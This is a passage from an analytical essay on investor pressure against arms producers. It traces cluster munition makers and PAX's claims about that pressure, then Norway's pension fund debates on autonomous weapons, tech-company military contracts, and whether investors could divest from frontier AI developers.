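| Poongsan | A few large local shareholders, small foreign stakes | South Korean government, Pakistan | Said it had ended two shells, advertised a third in 2017 |
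| Norinco | Chinese state, with loans and bonds | Marketed at foreign arms fairs | Still on PAX's list in 2018 |

Ownership explains part of this pattern. Norinco has no listed shares for foreign funds to sell, and Chinese banks can lend to it without breaking any of China's treaty commitments. Hanwha and Poongsan are listed, but South Korean investors own most of their shares. South Korea's National Pension Service had $427 million invested in Hanwha, Poongsan and LIG Nex1 in 2018. Managers are unlikely to worry about a Dutch pension fund's objections when their own country's public pension scheme is one of their main shareholders.

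Domestic demand seems to explain the two companies' different decisions better than the share of revenue that came from cluster munitions. The weapons were a small business for Textron, but Hanwha kept making them even though it is a diversified conglomerate. South Korea's government was still buying them when the American government had stopped, and a company that refuses its own government's orders for one weapon may put other contracts at risk.

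With so few companies, it is hard to separate the effects of home demand and foreign ownership. Textron had foreign investors and no home customer, while Hanwha and Poongsan were in the opposite position. Elbit is the most useful comparison because it had both outside investors and a weapon still in demand. The result was that a different company made the weapon.

### How far PAX's claim holds

PAX became more confident about its influence over time. Its campaign Stop Explosive Investments (2016) wrote that financial pressure had "likely" affected Textron's decision, and relied on the analyst's note. Two years later, Beenes and Uiterwaal, writing for PAX, said that the exits of Textron and Orbital ATK were "at least partly" the result of this pressure. Their histories of the two companies include no statement from either company that investors influenced its decision.

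The earlier wording fits the evidence on Textron better, though even "likely" may be too strong. Orbital ATK's loss of its customer is enough to explain its change in behavior. PAX could have made a stronger case with Singapore Technologies Engineering, whose president mentioned investors even though the company had no known loss of orders.

The treaty itself is another possible explanation for why producers stopped. By 2025, 18 countries had stopped producing cluster munitions, and all of them except Argentina had joined the Convention, according to UN News (2025). In the 17 that joined, the legal ban can explain the end of production without investor pressure. But some governments may have joined because their industries had little to lose, so the treaty does not necessarily explain every exit. The treaty also gave investors a clear reason to object to the weapon, so its influence on companies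 outside the member states is difficult to separate from that of investors.

### Production and purchases since 2022

Demand has returned since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine cluster munitions from American stocks, even though their failure rate exceeded the 1 percent limit for exports. Handicap International's summary of the latest Monitor, *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), reports that the State Department notified Congress in August 2026 of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye. Private companies from Türkiye, Bulgaria and the United States would handle the transfer, although Bulgaria is a party to the Convention.

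The 2026 Monitor found evidence of new production in nine countries: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. It also added Ukraine to its list of producers because newly reviewed evidence suggested that Ukraine had tested a missile with a cluster warhead in 2019. Israel resumed production with an American order, five years after announcing that its last known manufacturer had stopped.

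On 30 September 2025 the Pentagon awarded Tomer a contract to make the XM1208. Two members of Congress, Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), wrote to the defence secretary that the reported purchase was worth $210 million and that the Pentagon could order up to $829.1 million worth under the contract. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon awarded the contract without open competition, under a "public interest" exception.

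In November 2026, Haberler's *İsrailli Tomer'in ABD ordusuna 830 milyon dolarlık top mermisi satacağı bildirildi* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reported an $830 million deal for Tomer to supply the US Army with artillery shells. This is probably the same contract the Monitor describes, because the sums are almost identical, although Haberler says it runs for five years and the Monitor says three.

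No American company has produced cluster munitions in a decade, according to a joint statement by campaign groups published by the Quaker lobbying organisation FCNL (2026). The Monitor found no new production in the United States, but it found signs that the country plans some. The lack of American production could be a lasting effect of stigma, but the Army also had a practical reason to buy from Israel, where the shell was already available. Tomer is owned by the Israeli state and has no outside shareholders, whereas a listed American manufacturer would have to answer to its investors.

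## Applying the same pressure to autonomous weapons and AI developers

PAX turned to the technology industry in 2019, a year after its last report on cluster munition investors. Autonomous weapons had no treaty or agreed definition, and few companies admitted to making them. PAX therefore mostly had to ask companies what they would refuse to build, instead of looking for evidence of what they had made, as it had done for cluster munitions.

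### PAX's survey of technology companies

The survey in PAX's *Don’t be evil?*, named after Google's former motto, covered 50 companies in 12 countries. They ranged from Amazon and Samsung to small makers of drones and face-recognition software. Klare (2019), in *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*, explains that PAX sent each company a questionnaire and combined the answers with public information. It ranked the companies on three questions:

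- Is the company developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons?
- Does it work on relevant military projects?
- Has it committed not to contribute to such weapons?

PAX's *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots* reports that seven companies showed "best practice", 22 were of medium concern and 21 were of high concern. The seven were Google, the Japanese group SoftBank, the Russian face-recognition company VisionLabs, the British drone maker Animal Dynamics, the American mapping company Hivemapper, and Arbe Robotics and General Robotics of Israel. Thirteen of the 21 of high concern were American.

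A company's reply could affect its rating more than its work did. *New Report* (Gronlund 2019) lists the projects and replies behind the ratings.

| Company | Projects | Position in 2019 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | None listed | Principles ruled out AI for weapons | Best practice |
| General Robotics | Armed robot under remote control | A human must make the final decision | Best practice |
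| IBM | Supercomputers for nuclear weapons research | Not currently developing autonomous weapons | Medium |
| Amazon | Bid for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract | No clear position | High |
| Microsoft | Bid for JEDI, HoloLens headsets | No clear position | High |
| SenseTime | Face recognition for Chinese police | No commitment | High |

General Robotics sells an armed robot but could still be rated as showing best practice because PAX was assessing autonomy, not arms in general. IBM's rating is harder to defend. PAX rated IBM better than Microsoft because of a statement about what IBM was "currently" doing, which does not commit the company to anything next year.

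Google's better position was largely due to its employees. In April 2018, thousands of them signed an open letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret video images. That June, Google decided not to renew its Maven contract and published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons. It told PAX that it had since reviewed more than 100 projects and deals.

PAX wanted other companies to make similar promises. PAX's survey *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* asked them to have an ethics committee assess every project and to bar customers by contract from using their technology in lethal autonomous weapons. It also asked them to tell employees what they were working on and let them object. PAX addressed these requests to companies and their staff, not to banks or pension funds. The survey was one of four reports in the Reprogramming War series,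 and the others covered governments, arms manufacturers and universities.

A company can withdraw a promise more easily than it can rebuild a closed production line. In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on national security. By then Google had joined the cloud contract that replaced JEDI, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all three of which PAX had rated as high concern.

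### Norway's proposal to exclude autonomous weapons

Investors came closest to a formal rule in Norway, where a government-appointed committee under the law professor Ola Mestad reviewed the pension fund's ethical guidelines. The committee's June 2020 report, *Values and Responsibility*, proposed adding "lethal autonomous weapons" to the list of weapons whose producers the fund must avoid, directly after cluster munitions. The rule would have covered companies that developed or produced the weapons or made their key components.

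The committee objected to letting a machine decide when, how and against whom to use lethal force. It accepted that machines might one day distinguish soldiers from civilians well enough to satisfy the laws of war, but argued that even then nobody could properly be held accountable for the decision. The case against cluster munitions rested on the civilians they killed. Better technology could in principle answer that objection, but not the committee's.

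The committee did not include autonomous weapons among the proposals it thought might affect the fund's returns. It presumably expected to exclude few companies, if any, at first.

The Council on Ethics, which advises the fund, agreed, noting in *Consultation NOU 2020* (2020) that it had previously warned that such weapons might violate humanitarian principles. PAX also supported the change, arguing in *Reflections on the recommendations of the Ethics Committee* that a criterion would allow the fund to talk to companies before they built the weapons. It hoped other investors would follow, as they had after the fund's earlier changes to its weapons rules.

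The government declined in April 2021. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Strengthening of the ethical framework for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2021), the government agreed that autonomous weapons were fundamentally problematic but chose to wait because there was no clear definition and the committee had found that nobody was using them yet.

The second reason was already doubtful. A month earlier, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya had described attacks in 2020 involving the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which it said could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had selected and killed anyone by itself. But Israel's Harpy, which finds and attacks radars without further instructions, had been on sale since the 1990s. Whether either drone is a "lethal autonomous weapon" depends on the definition, so the government's second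 reason partly depended on its first.

By 2024 the Norwegian government's main argument against excluding autonomous weapons was that they lacked a definition. *Statens pensjonsfond 2024* (2024) adds that parliament's finance committee expects the fund to get a criterion once a sufficiently precise definition exists. Norway has therefore largely postponed the exclusion rather than rejected it.

The issue came up again in August 2026, when Svein Gjedrem's committee, in a new review of the guidelines, asked the Norwegian Red Cross why the fund should exclude some autonomous weapons. The reply, Norges Røde Kors' *Presiseringer og svar etter møte med Gjedrem-utvalget 7. august* (2026), proposes excluding two categories of autonomous weapons, those developed to operate without meaningful human control and those designed for use against people. The Red Cross would mainly target the companies that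 make the finished weapon, but also suppliers of software that identifies and selects targets or decides to use force.

The Red Cross pointed out that Norway had told the United Nations in 2024 that autonomous weapons without meaningful human control were already illegal. This makes it awkward for the government to say that it cannot define them well enough for its pension fund. But a fund has to decide in advance which companies' shares to sell, which is somewhat different from a commander applying a broad legal principle to a particular attack.

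Gjedrem's committee delivered its report in October 2026, and the debate since then has mostly been about its proposal on nuclear weapons. In *Det finnes grenser i krig*, the aid organisation Norwegian People's Aid (Norsk Folkehjelp) makes the broader demand that the fund avoid all weapons with unacceptable humanitarian consequences, whether or not a treaty bans them.

### Defining an autonomous weapon

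Investors can identify a cluster munition from its specifications. "Meaningful human control" is harder to check because it depends on how an army uses a weapon. The same drone might attack with or without an operator's approval of each target, depending on a software setting that the manufacturer could change after the sale. An investor would often have to rely on the company's assurances, as PAX did in 2019.

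Norway excluded cluster munition producers before a treaty banned the weapons, which gives supporters of an exclusion a good answer to anyone who thinks investors need an international ban first.

The precedent helps less with the problem of definition. When the fund acted in 2005, people disagreed about which cluster munitions were acceptable, but they could recognise one, and Hanwha later admitted making them. Few companies are likely to confirm that their product kills without human control. The precedent works best for a narrow group of weapons, such as drones built and sold to find and attack people without an operator's approval. The fund could start with these and leave harder cases for later, much as it acted on cluster munitions before diplomats had agreed on the exceptions.

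In November 2026, governments decided to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which may bring a United Nations definition closer. A binding treaty remains uncertain because the United States and Russia have both resisted one.

Even a nonbinding text could give Norway the definition its parliament is waiting for. But the talks are under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, which never produced an agreement on cluster munitions. If governments that want a ban write their own treaty without the main producers, as they did for cluster munitions, investors could get a clear definition that the largest arms-producing countries reject.

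### Technology with civilian uses

Cluster munitions have no civilian use, but drones, cloud services and image recognition have many. PAX told the Norwegian government that, in its experience, goods designed specifically for military purposes become dual-use only if civilians later adopt them. AI has often moved from civilian to military use instead. Google and Microsoft, for example, developed cloud services for businesses and then sold them to armed forces.

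The fund's practice on nuclear weapons suggests how it might treat such products. According to the Council on Ethics, the fund had not excluded companies for making products that had other uses besides nuclear weapons. The Mestad committee wanted to keep this practice but thought exceptions might become necessary if dual-use products became more common. By that standard, the fund would probably not exclude a developer for making a general AI model, but it could exclude one for writing targeting software for an autonomous drone.

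Much of the concern about technology companies is about their customers, and Norway has a rule for some of these cases. In June 2021, parliament adopted a criterion for companies that sell weapons to states that seriously and systematically violate the laws of war, according to Urgewald's *Norwegian Government Pension Fund introduces ethical investment criterion for weapons companies* (2021). Norway's government pension fund used it in 2023 to exclude two companies that had sold military equipment to Myanmar. Because the rule is based on conduct, it does not require a definition of an autonomous weapon, but somebody would have to decide whether a cloud contract counts as selling weapons.

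A product's share of revenue mainly affects how the company responds to pressure, since a diversified company can usually give up a small product. Google gave up Project Maven without much effect on its business. Palantir and the drone company Anduril depend far more on defence and security work. PAX rated both as high concern, alongside Amazon and Microsoft, but investors could not expect Palantir and Anduril to give up that work as easily as Google gave up Maven.

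### Investors and the large technology companies

The most prominent attempts to influence these companies through their investors have concerned Israel's use of their technology. In October 2024, the Norwegian insurer Storebrand sold its shares in Palantir, worth about $24 million, because it feared that the company's work for Israel could contribute to violations of international law. Palantir's share price more than tripled over the following year. One small sale could hardly have prevented the rise, and other investors were still willing to buy the shares.

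Microsoft did cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry in September 2025, though it kept Israel as a customer for other services. *The Guardian* had reported the month before that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. A group of shareholders had filed a resolution about the company's human rights checks, but employees had also protested, and Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting. As with Textron, other explanations for the decision seem stronger than investor pressure.

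Before Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, Norges Bank, which manages the pension fund, announced that it would go against the board's advice and vote for a shareholder proposal on the risks of operating in countries with significant human rights concerns. The proposal asked only for a report on those risks and did not require Microsoft to give up military customers or restrict autonomous weapons.

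Shareholder votes have less force at companies controlled by their founders. Alphabet's founders hold about half of the votes through a special class of shares, and Palantir's founders also have special shares that give them close to half. If all Alphabet shareholders vote and the founders oppose a resolution, one that gets 20 percent of the vote has the support of about 40 percent of the votes the founders don't hold. Such a result may embarrass managers, but a resolution is very unlikely to pass without the founders' support.

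Pension funds have even less influence over private companies. Anduril had no listed shares in 2019, and OpenAI and Anthropic raised money for years from venture investors and large technology companies. A pension fund that objected to their work could put pressure on them mostly through its shares in backers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet.

Divesting from those backers would be a much larger step than divesting from Textron. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft made up about 5.4 percent of Norway's fund in November 2025, and IPE reports that the risk of having to sell such large holdings was one reason for suspending the ethical code.

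If the three companies returned ten percentage points more than the rest of the fund in one year, excluding them would lower the fund's return by about 0.54 percentage points. By comparison, the Norwegian government calculates that all its ethical exclusions raised the return of the fund's share index by 0.48 points in 2023. The exclusion list had 164 companies at the end of that year, so three technology companies could matter about as much as all of them. Excluding the three could also raise returns, and the average cost of the exclusions since 2006 was only 0.03 points a year. But a politician who supports excluding Microsoft has to be prepared to defend the decision after a year in which technology shares rise sharply.

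### When the government is the customer

South Korea's demand for cluster munitions helped keep Hanwha and Poongsan in the business even though foreign investors excluded them. The Pentagon is an even more important customer for military AI, and in 2026 it showed that refusing its demands can hurt a company.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had restricted the Pentagon's use of them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to remove these limits, arguing that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

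Anthropic had set roughly the kind of limit PAX asked for in 2019, and its largest potential military customer punished it. An investor who wants a company to refuse such work therefore has to offset the risk of losing other contracts, and a pension fund with 1 percent of the shares can do little to offset that risk. Investors could still help by publicly supporting managers who already want to refuse. The dispute also shows that a limit can be conditional. A company that objects because AI is unreliable may drop its objection when the technology improves, while the Mestad committee would still object.

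Norway could also face Stoltenberg's charge of inconsistency again if it buys from companies its fund refuses to own. Norges Røde Kors answers that the state buys weapons to defend the country and owns shares to make money. That answer would be harder to justify if Norway bought the kind of autonomous weapons its fund had called unacceptable.

### Divesting from developers of frontier AI

People who object to military AI want companies to refuse certain customers or uses. Others think that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is dangerous whoever uses it, because people might lose control of it or use it to cause a catastrophe, so a contract clause against autonomous weapons would not satisfy them. PAX's survey, the Norwegian proposal and the pressure on Palantir and Microsoft all concerned military or security uses, which makes them poor precedents for divesting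 from frontier AI itself.

Defining the product might be easier for AI models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. An investor could exclude every company with a model above such a threshold, much as the Convention defines cluster munitions partly by the number of submunitions. But the amount of computation is only a rough measure of danger, so the threshold would cover a carefully tested large model and miss a smaller one trained to help with cyberattacks.

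Investors would find it much harder to agree that frontier AI is an unacceptable product. Cluster munitions had already killed many civilians when Norway excluded their producers, whereas the worst dangers of frontier AI are predictions. The Norwegian government also wants its exclusions to reflect values that most Norwegians share, and in 2021 it declined to exclude producers of alcohol, or of weapons in general, because it saw no such consensus. Frontier AI has many beneficial uses, so a ban on investing in its developers would probably lack consensus too.

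A conduct-based rule might be more realistic. The Mestad Committee kept a general criterion for "other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms" because new problems might not fit the existing categories. A fund could use such a rule against a developer that released a model despite serious safety failures, without condemning the whole industry. The fund would need evidence about the company's testing and safeguards, much of which only the company has.

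Refusing to finance a frontier developer could matter more than refusing to finance Textron, which had little need for outside money when it stopped making cluster munitions. Frontier developers have raised enormous sums for computing power, so an investor who declines to buy their new shares or bonds withholds money they would have received. AI companies are also a much larger part of the market, so other investors would want more compensation for holding the shares that ethical funds avoided. In Berk and van Binsbergen's model, a boycott of 27 percent of the market has about twelve times the effect of the cluster munitions example, but the effect is still small. The boycott would also require a third of investors to give up that much of the market.
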